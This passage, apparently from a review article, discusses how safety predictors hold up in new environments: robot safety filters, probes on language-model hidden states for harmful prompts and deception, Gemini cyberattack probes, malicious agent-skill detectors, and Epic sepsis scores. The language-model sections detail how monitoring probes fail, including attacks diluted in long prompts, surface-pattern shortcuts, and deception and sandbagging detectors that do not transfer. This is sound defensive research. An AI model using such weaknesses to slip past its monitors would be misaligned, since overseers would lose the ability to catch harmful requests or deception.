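The test was easier than the one Kenton and colleagues set. The safety model was frozen, but the agent kept learning in the new task, so it could learn to discount misleading predictions, which a frozen blocker with a fixed threshold cannot do. Mani and colleagues also changed the inputs to describe the robot's surroundings in the same format in both tasks.

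The safety model also worked better when it learned from the agent's past strategies as well as its current one. The number of steps before harm depends partly on how the agent behaves, so a model trained on one strategy may learn patterns specific to that strategy. Richter's group had a similar problem in 2014, when its collision labels depended on how recklessly the simulated car drove.

Delayed harm remained a weakness. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track can't escape, but the model would score its position as safe because the harm is many steps away.

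### New terrain, robots and definitions of harm

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) aim to predict further ahead. Their predictor for simulated four-legged robots estimates the probability that the robot will avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, over a fixed number of future steps. A stumble can make a fall unavoidable several steps before it happens, so they also label those earlier states unsafe, but give these labels less weight because they are less certain. With a discount of 0.95 per step, for example, a state 20 steps before a failure would count 36% as much as the failure state itself.

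Ju and colleagues also train several copies of the predictor and rely on the lowest survival estimates. If five copies gave survival probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90%, 60% and 40%, the average would be 75%, but the average of the lowest two would be 50%. The system uses these estimates to make small changes to the robot's actions, both during training and afterwards. This avoids one problem with blockers, because the agent learns to act with the safety system in place.

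The robots failed less often under noise, pushes and changes in terrain than robots trained with standard methods. But the training simulations also included varied conditions and disturbances, so the tests don't show how the predictor would handle a completely unfamiliar type of hazard. With a longer prediction horizon, the predictor caught more delayed failures, but it was harder to train and could be too cautious in changed conditions.

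*CrossSafe* (2026) provides a stricter test by training a safety filter on four types of robot and testing it on a fifth, with each of the five types held out in turn. On the unseen robots, the filter intervened on 9.2% of steps and the collision rate fell from 64.1% to 49.8%. The filter worked even when the new robot had seven joints per arm and all the training robots had six. It clearly transferred, but a collision rate of about one half is far from safe. Intervention can also reduce task success. A comparison filter lowered the collision rate on unseen robots to 53.8%, but the task success rate fell from 32.2% to 16.7%.

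Other recent filters deal with changes in what counts as unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) compared three fixed filters, each with its own failure classifier, to a single filter that takes an image of the forbidden situation as an input. When the researchers placed a new forbidden region between two old ones, only the adjustable filter detected it. A change of rule is a concept shift, and as with grip on a wet floor, the solution was to give the model the missing information. Someone still has to know that the rule has changed and supply the image.

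*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses written instructions for the same purpose. In a block-stacking task, the filter performed best when only the blocks' colours were new. The researchers also tested it on a cylinder and a cube of the same colour, so only shape could identify the right object. They concluded that the filter relied on both colour and shape. A test like this can reveal a shortcut that would stay hidden if colour and shape always changed together.

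Even a predictor that works on new tasks may not reduce failures when it is used to trigger interventions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a language model that predicts when an AI agent will fail, with an AUC of 0.936 on 1,372 held-out cases. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either warned the agent or undid its last action and let it try again. The paper concludes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee effective prevention, for a reason similar to the one in the grid world. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded, and the AUC doesn't measure how often either happens.

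## Language-model experiments: small classifiers of harmful text and deception

Robot and highway predictors use named features, such as clearance or speed, while classifiers attached to language models usually use features that nobody named. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer of the model revises this list, called the token's hidden state, using the tokens that came before. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the hidden state has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The language model computes the hidden states anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

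The simplest probe is a linear head, σ(w·h + b), that takes the hidden state h as input instead of hand-built features. The entries of h are features the language model learned while training to predict text, and a single entry often mixes several unrelated concepts.

Word counts are the hand-built alternative, because a person decides to count words and ignore everything else. A naive Bayes classifier turns the counts into a logit:

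logit = b + Σ n(word) × log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

Here n(word) is the number of times a word occurs in the prompt. This is also a linear head, with one weight per word. If "bomb" makes up 0.2% of the words in harmful training prompts and 0.001% in harmless ones, the ratio is 200 and each occurrence adds about 5.3 to the logit. The classifier doesn't use word order or context, so it shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from vocabulary alone.

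### A test that word counts can pass

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on the hidden state of a prompt's last token, which can contain information from the whole prompt. They combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each, and set aside a fifth of the combined data for testing. Their main classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. Its accuracy was above 98% for every combination of datasets and language models.

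Naive Bayes classifiers using counts of single words or short sequences did nearly as well on the same tests. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This suggests that the test is too easy to show whether the probes track harm or surface patterns, since a probe that tracked harm itself would also score close to 100%. Wang and colleagues go further and take it as a sign that the probes rely on surface patterns too. The word-count classifiers were tested only on familiar datasets, so it is unknown whether they would transfer better or worse than the probes.

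The test is easy because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so any difference between the datasets in length, punctuation or phrasing helps predict the label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how detectable such differences are in 18 datasets of ordinary prompts and attacks on language models. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using the language model's hidden state. Most of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so identifying the dataset was usually enough to label the prompt.

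### From 99% to zero

Wang and colleagues then treated datasets as environments. For seven language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the accuracy for four of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

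| Language model | Harmful training set | Familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

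Even in the last row, which has the best results on both harmful datasets, the probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts. Using larger language models did not help. Probes on hidden states from the first or middle layer gave similar results, with accuracy on AdvBench between 23% and 46%.

Sentence form may be part of the explanation. Alpaca consists of instructions, whereas ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe could separate them by treating questions as harmful. AdvBench prompts are often commands, which such a probe would classify as harmless.

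### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Each new test set contains only one class, so the accuracies cannot show whether a probe had stopped scoring one class above the other or only needed a different threshold.

The Gemma-3-27B probe in the first row flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench ones. The flagged Dolly prompts therefore scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUC for the two datasets together could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898. In nine of the 14 combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. These probes would clearly fail as blockers at their original threshold, but the published figures do not show how much of their ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones they had lost.

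Fomin's study applies leave-one-environment-out testing to 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the same probes caught only 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench. A probe can therefore keep much of its ability to rank prompts in new environments even when its accuracy at a fixed threshold is poor.

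The figure of 0.912 pools all the held-out prompts, so many of its comparisons are between prompts from different datasets, the same weakness described earlier for programming agents. It also mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes. Fomin gives an average AUC within the datasets that contain both classes, but only for probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list with few nonzero entries. That average was 0.867, so the ranking held up fairly well within new datasets too.

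Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. Part of this variation is trivial, because the best threshold for a dataset of only harmful prompts is one that flags everything. Still, even if a better threshold exists for a new source of text, an engineer would need labelled examples from that source to find it.

Fomin's probes were trained on 16 datasets at a time and Wang's on two, which may explain why Fomin's did better. Fomin's caught 90.8% of AdvBench, while none of Wang's caught more than 43.4%. However, Fomin's datasets were less varied than their number suggests. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts have similar hidden states, and when Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so the success on AdvBench had depended on training with HarmBench. Results also depended on the language model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9%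 of one held-out set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while probes on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having the language model GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

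This is better evidence than the word-count comparison, because the correct label changed while the sentence pattern stayed the same. But the rewritten sentences were strange. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". Some of the sentences may resemble misspelt or disguised attacks more than anything a person would ask.

A second test avoids this problem. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. Training did little to prevent these errors, because harmful intent, sentence form and alarming words occurred together in the training data, so a classifier could fit it equally well using any of them.

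Wang and colleagues also paraphrased the rewritten prompts to remove the original sentence pattern. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, which they interpret as confirmation that the probes had relied on the pattern. But the same kind of probe labelled most of HarmBench harmless, so it may label almost any unfamiliar text harmless, which would also raise accuracy on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way and checking whether the probes still caught them would separate the two explanations.

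The language models themselves did much better when instructed to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe. Three of them were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so the models probably have the relevant information. A probe may not have had access to it, though, because a model computes different hidden states when it is asked about safety than when it simply receives the prompt. Wang and colleagues did not report this test for the rewritten sentences, so it is unclear how the models would have classified them.

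### Linear and multilayer probes on the same hidden states

Wang and colleagues repeated the rewriting test on Gemma-3-4B with logistic regression and with a multilayer network of 100 hidden units. All the classifiers had 99.0% accuracy on familiar prompts and fell to about 23–30% on the rewritten ones. On the paraphrases, the network reached 90.2% and the SVM 82.7%. The paraphrases were all harmless, so the network's higher accuracy shows only that it raised fewer false alarms. It might also have missed more attacks. An SVM can be linear or use a kernel, and Wang and colleagues count theirs among the linear methods, so the comparison does not include a clear example of a kernel method.

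In a larger comparison, Fomin tested a linear head and a network with 512 hidden units on every held-out dataset, using the same hidden states as input to both.

| Held-out dataset | Linear head | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in emails (LLMail) | 71.4% | 45.8% |
| Attacks in several languages (Yanismiraoui) | 55.8% | 45.6% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Attempts to extract a password (Mosscap) | 79.4% | 84.4% |
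| Mixed attacks and harmless prompts (Jayavibhav) | 69.1% | 75.6% |
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Average accuracy over all 17 datasets | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Pooled AUC | 0.912 | 0.841 |

The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and the linear head on four, with two ties. The network lost by larger margins than it won by, so the average accuracies were almost equal. An engineer could not predict which model would do better on the next dataset. The linear head has a clearer lead in pooled AUC, although inconsistent scores between training runs also lower that measure. Fomin used one standard configuration of the network, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

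A third classifier in the study scored each prompt by its distance from the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. It is the closest any of these studies comes to a kernel method. It was 76.0% accurate with every prompt weighted equally, compared with 81.8% for the linear head, and did much worse on instructions hidden inside documents.

These results fit the two-feature example. A linear head already separated the familiar datasets almost perfectly, so the network had no curved relationship left to learn from them. It learned a different boundary among the many that fit those datasets, and how well that boundary classified the new datasets was mostly luck.

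### Removing shortcuts from thousands of features

With named features, an engineer can fit a model in each environment and drop the features whose weights change. Fomin tried a version of this on the sparse-autoencoder features. If wⱼ is a feature's weight in the full model and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, its retention is:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.2. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed those 14 as shortcuts.

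Deleting those 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Removing a shortcut feature usually removes its signal from a risk predictor with four hand-built features, but may remove almost none of it from one with thousands of overlapping features.

Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the entries. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, with a rise of 21.4 points on the email attacks and a fall of 34.4 on the tool attacks. The directions that identify datasets apparently overlap with those that identify attacks. Seven standard remedies, including adversarial training of the kind used in the highway study and several ways of reweighting the data, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7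 points.

### Deception probes that rank the wrong way round

Studies of deception report a separate AUC for each dataset, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the classifiers' failures. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In one dataset, the model was instructed to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. A second used role-play, and a third collected answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe.

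Within the factual dataset, the linear probes had AUCs of at least 0.998. A multilayer network did no better, which suggests that the dataset had no useful non-linear pattern left to learn. Kumar gives the network's results only for this dataset, so they don't show how well it transfers to others.

Probes often ranked the cases backwards when moved to another dataset, with an AUC below 0.5 in 11 of the 24 transfers. The lowest AUC was 0.147, for the 27-billion-parameter model's factual probe on the contradicted beliefs. Some transfers worked well. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe had an AUC of 0.874 on the factual dataset and 0.854 on the contradicted beliefs. On the largest model, the same two transfers had AUCs of 0.774 and 0.222.

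Kumar tested whether the failures came from taking hidden states at the wrong layer for the new dataset and concluded that they did not. This check is hard to rely on because its starting average for the largest model is 0.602, while the six transfer results it is supposed to reproduce average 0.418.

The labels are another possible explanation. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite being instructed to deceive. The probes did just as well on these cases as on real lies, so they may have detected the instruction. That shortcut would not help catch deception that nobody requested.

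These probes would have passed Wang's comparison with word counts, since a word-count classifier had an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.56 on the factual dataset. Beating word counts shows that a probe uses some signal beyond vocabulary, but not whether that signal will be the same in other settings.

### Changes of style

Kumar also asked the models to respond in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang or sarcasm. The average AUC of the factual probes fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop.

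For the largest model, the published results support a different account of how much the extra styles and the change of layer each contributed. The probe trained with extra styles used a different layer, and Kumar also reports results at that layer for a probe trained without them.

| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Plain training data, original layer | 0.485 |
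| Plain training data, new layer | 0.921 |
| Plain data plus four other styles, new layer | 0.983 |

Changing the layer accounts for 0.436 of the improvement and varying the training data for 0.062. Both layers looked almost perfect on familiar data, so ordinary testing could not have shown which to use. Varied training data still helped, especially with sarcasm, where the AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

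### Choosing the features that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, changed which features a linear probe could use. They trained on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and calculated the 100 principal components of the model's hidden states, the directions along which the training data vary most. They then looked for a small set of these components on which a probe trained only on role-play would also detect deception in other settings.

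| Probe | AUC on reports of insider trading | AUC on deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The method in the third row starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUC on labelled cases from the new dataset, stopping at about 15. The weights still come from role-play. The result nearly matches that of a probe trained on the new data, which shows that a linear head had enough capacity and that the original probe had put its weight on the wrong components. The unlearnable rules that Haralambiev describes therefore did not cause these failures.

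Using only the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the features. Using only those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new dataset scored below chance on deliberate underperformance. A component can predict deception strongly in both datasets but in opposite directions, like the shortcut in the two-feature example.

An engineer facing a new environment has no labels from it, so the second row is the more realistic result. A language model compared the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how well it would generalise. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on insider trading, but only 25% on underperformance. The descriptions give learned features something like the names that hand-built features already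 have, so a judge can use background knowledge to choose among them. The study covers one language model and one training dataset, and no multilayer probes.

### Attacks inside very long prompts

The strongest case for a more complicated probe comes from a system in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on attacks in prompts that contained whole code repositories and could approach a million tokens.

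The basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains an attack of 100 tokens that score +10 each, and all the other tokens score −1. The average is −0.9988, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. Taking the highest score instead would give +10.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless code | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
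|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Multilayer, weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.4% |
| Multilayer, highest weighted average in any 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.5% |
| Multilayer, weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.9% |

The second probe passes each hidden state through a two-layer network and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still missed most of the long attacks. Replacing the linear probe's average with the highest moving average nearly eliminated the misses without adding hidden layers. Most of the failure came from how the probe combined tokens, and either a better rule for combining them or long training examples could fix it.

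The multilayer network did help once the combining rule was right. The linear probe with a moving average raised far more false alarms than the fourth probe in the table, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. But the comparison may be unfair to linear models. On a set of public tasks where the environment did not change, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. The selected probe also did worse than the linear probe with a moving average on attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, missing 42% of them compared with 14%.

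The team's way of handling uncertain cases resembles Richter's use of a prior. The system uses the probe's score to classify a prompt if the score is very high or very low, and otherwise passes the prompt to a full language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Unlike Richter's count of nearby cases, this rule depends on the probe's own confidence, so an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model.

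### Training data without an easy shortcut

*LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Its dataset has 800 controlled examples, built so that vocabulary could not reveal whether an operation was allowed. The same operation could be allowed under one task and forbidden under another, and word counts and text length were close to useless for predicting which applied.

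The examples came in four forms: ordinary language, Python code, structured data and a mixture. Yu and colleagues trained small probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, leaving out one form, then tested them on that form in new subject areas. The probes had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00. They had to learn how an operation related to its task, because nothing simpler fitted the training data, and that relation stayed the same when the form changed.

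Real packages were harder to classify. Yu and colleagues collected 5,830 packages from five sources and trained a detector that combined three logistic heads. With all five sources represented in training, the detector had an average AUC of 0.990 and an F1 score of 93.9%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious packages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. When they held out one source, the AUC fell to 0.803 and the F1 score to 73.2%. The detector still did better than the two other hidden-state methods they tested.

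Pooling the results obscured a difference between environments even when no source was held out. The detector falsely flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of all harmless packages, depending on the language model. When each source counted equally, the rate was 8.0% to 11.2%. The two rates differ because a single source supplied 89.9% of the harmless packages and so dominated the pooled rate.

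## Hospital risk scores in use at new sites

Many hospitals use linear risk predictors trained elsewhere. A software company fits a score to records from a few health systems, then installs it in hundreds of other hospitals. Those hospitals admit different patients, record different things and start treatment at different points, so both the features and the risk associated with them can change. The inputs are mostly named quantities such as age and heart rate, so these scores are more like Richter's collision model than a probe on hidden states.

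One widely studied score predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most valuable if it comes before staff suspect sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to a large share of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression with a weight penalty, fitted to 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medications, and it produced a score from 0 to 100.

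In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

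Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

The sepsis label changed along with the hospital, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 doesn't measure transfer alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

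Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning each hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a fuller statement, in which Epic counted the 183 patients as a success because staff might otherwise have missed them.

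A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would have missed even more cases, and no threshold changes the AUC. Tuning could have improved the ranking only by changing the model's coefficients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version's coefficients as static, so this was apparently not possible.

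Results elsewhere varied widely. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of several Epic models that put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier validations. The lowest came from a second Michigan study, which used a stricter test.

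### Features that record what the staff did

Some inputs to a hospital score describe the staff's response to the illness. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis.

Suppose 5% of patients in each of two hospitals have sepsis. In the first hospital, doctors give antibiotics to 80% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others. The second does a lot of surgery and gives antibiotics routinely before operations, so 90% of patients with sepsis and 60% of the others receive them.

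| Invented hospital | Risk of sepsis if the patient has antibiotics | AUC of antibiotics as the only feature |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics mainly on suspicion | 46% | 0.88 |
| Antibiotics routine before surgery | 7% | 0.65 |

A score trained in the first hospital would assign a 46% risk to patients in the second hospital whose actual risk is 7%. This is concept shift, and a more flexible model would make the same error, because the feature is either present or absent and so has no curve to fit. Even in the first hospital, where the AUC is high, the score would rise only after a doctor had acted.

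Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic model depended on such information. They tested it on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations with earlier and earlier cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. For comparison, they built a logistic regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders.

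| Predictions included | Epic model: AUC | Epic model: cases caught | Model without orders: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | not reported |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before the first treatment or test order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

The last step lowered the Epic model's AUC by 0.15 and the other model's by 0.09. More than half of the Epic model's drop could therefore come from having to predict earlier, with less data. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the Epic model having relied on doctors' suspicions.

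The scoring method may also explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. Each patient was given their highest score from before the cut-off. For a patient with sepsis, the cut-off often came soon after admission, while a patient with no such orders could reach a high score at any time before discharge.

Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said their published results included a 44% reduction in the odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. An alert can help patients even if the score behind it ranks them poorly, for example by prompting a nurse to look again, so evidence of benefit in one hospital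 doesn't show that the score predicts well in another.

### A second version with local tuning

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the linear model with gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It also adopted a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records.

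*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model on the same 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site.

| Health system | Second version: AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median length of stay |
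|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 0.9 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 1.25 days |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.2 days |

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that boosted trees transfer better than a linear model, because the model type, the definition of sepsis and the use of local data changed together. All four systems had tuned the second version to their own patients, so none was a held-out environment, and the study could not test the untuned model. A logistic regression refitted to each system's records might have improved as much.

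The thresholds differed greatly even after tuning. A hospital in Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the team moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But staff could see the alerts during the study, and the Sepsis-3 label requires orders for a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the label it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no significant change in how often patients met the sepsis criteria after the new model went live.

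Dutta's study avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. It used a copy of the second version that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had trained on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Excluding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics didn't lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The lactate exclusion also raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure rises when a larger share of the tested patients have the condition. This suggests the remaining patients were sicker and harder to tell apart, so the lower AUC may not mean the model relied on lactate orders.

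### Which patients and which definition

A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. In Dutta's data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, so many of the pairs behind the overall AUC compare a very ill patient with someone who went home the same day. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The pooled scores for AI agents had the same weakness.

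Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so many patients there were probably easy to rule out, which may explain part of the difference between the four health systems. Wong and colleagues offer a related explanation. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where patients are more complex and more sepsis begins during the stay, and sepsis that begins then is harder to predict.

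The definition of sepsis affects AUC about as much as the hospital does. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues found AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions. That range of 0.09 is almost as wide as the 0.10 across Wong's four systems. If a developer uses one definition and a hospital tests the model with another, the AUC can fall even with the same patients and model.

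### Linear models and trees on unseen patient groups

In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) compared types of models that used gene activity in the blood to predict which sepsis patients would die. Their data came from four independent studies with 936 patients, 248 of whom died. They trained each model on three of the studies and tested it on the fourth. The inputs were either the activity of 7,660 genes or 50 pathway scores, each summarising a group of genes that biologists had linked to a common process.

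| Model | AUC with 7,660 genes | AUC with 50 pathway scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard settings | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 0.608 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.548 | 0.540 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.604 | 0.512 |

All the models performed close to chance. With genes as inputs, changing the penalty improved logistic regression about as much as switching to the best tree model did. The penalty was tuned by holding out each training study in turn, without using the test patients. The tree models had fixed settings and might also have improved with tuning. LightGBM with both genes and pathways had the highest AUC, 0.609, but this was not meaningfully better than the tuned logistic regression.

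The smallest study had 35 patients and nine deaths. If the four studies are weighted equally, an average AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so chance could explain many of the differences in the table. The experiment does not support the idea that flexible models transfer better, but it is too small to rule out a modest advantage. Its inputs also differ greatly from the few vital signs that a bedside score might use.

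### What recalibration can recover

Shukla's results show that ranking and calibration can fail separately. The two logistic regressions with standard settings ranked patients about equally badly, with AUCs near 0.55 for genes and 0.56 for pathways, but their calibration was very different. The average gap between the predicted risk and the observed death rate was 59 percentage points with genes and 21 with pathways.

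Some of this error came from how the models were trained rather than from the move to a new hospital. Shukla and colleagues weighted the training cases so that deaths and survivals counted equally, although only 26% of the patients had died. This alone would tend to raise the predicted risks by more than 20 percentage points, about the size of the whole gap for the pathway model. The gene model also had 7,660 weights in its linear head but fewer than 1,000 training patients, so it could fit the training data perfectly and make extreme predictions.

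The usual way to recalibrate a logistic score is to estimate two numbers from labelled local cases:

new logit = a + b × old logit

The constant a shifts all the risks up or down, and b makes the predictions more or less extreme. Suppose a well-calibrated score moves from a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis to one where 2.2% do, which are the highest and lowest rates in Wong's four systems. If patients with sepsis have the same mix of features in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, then a is −1.22 and b is 1. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 6.9%.

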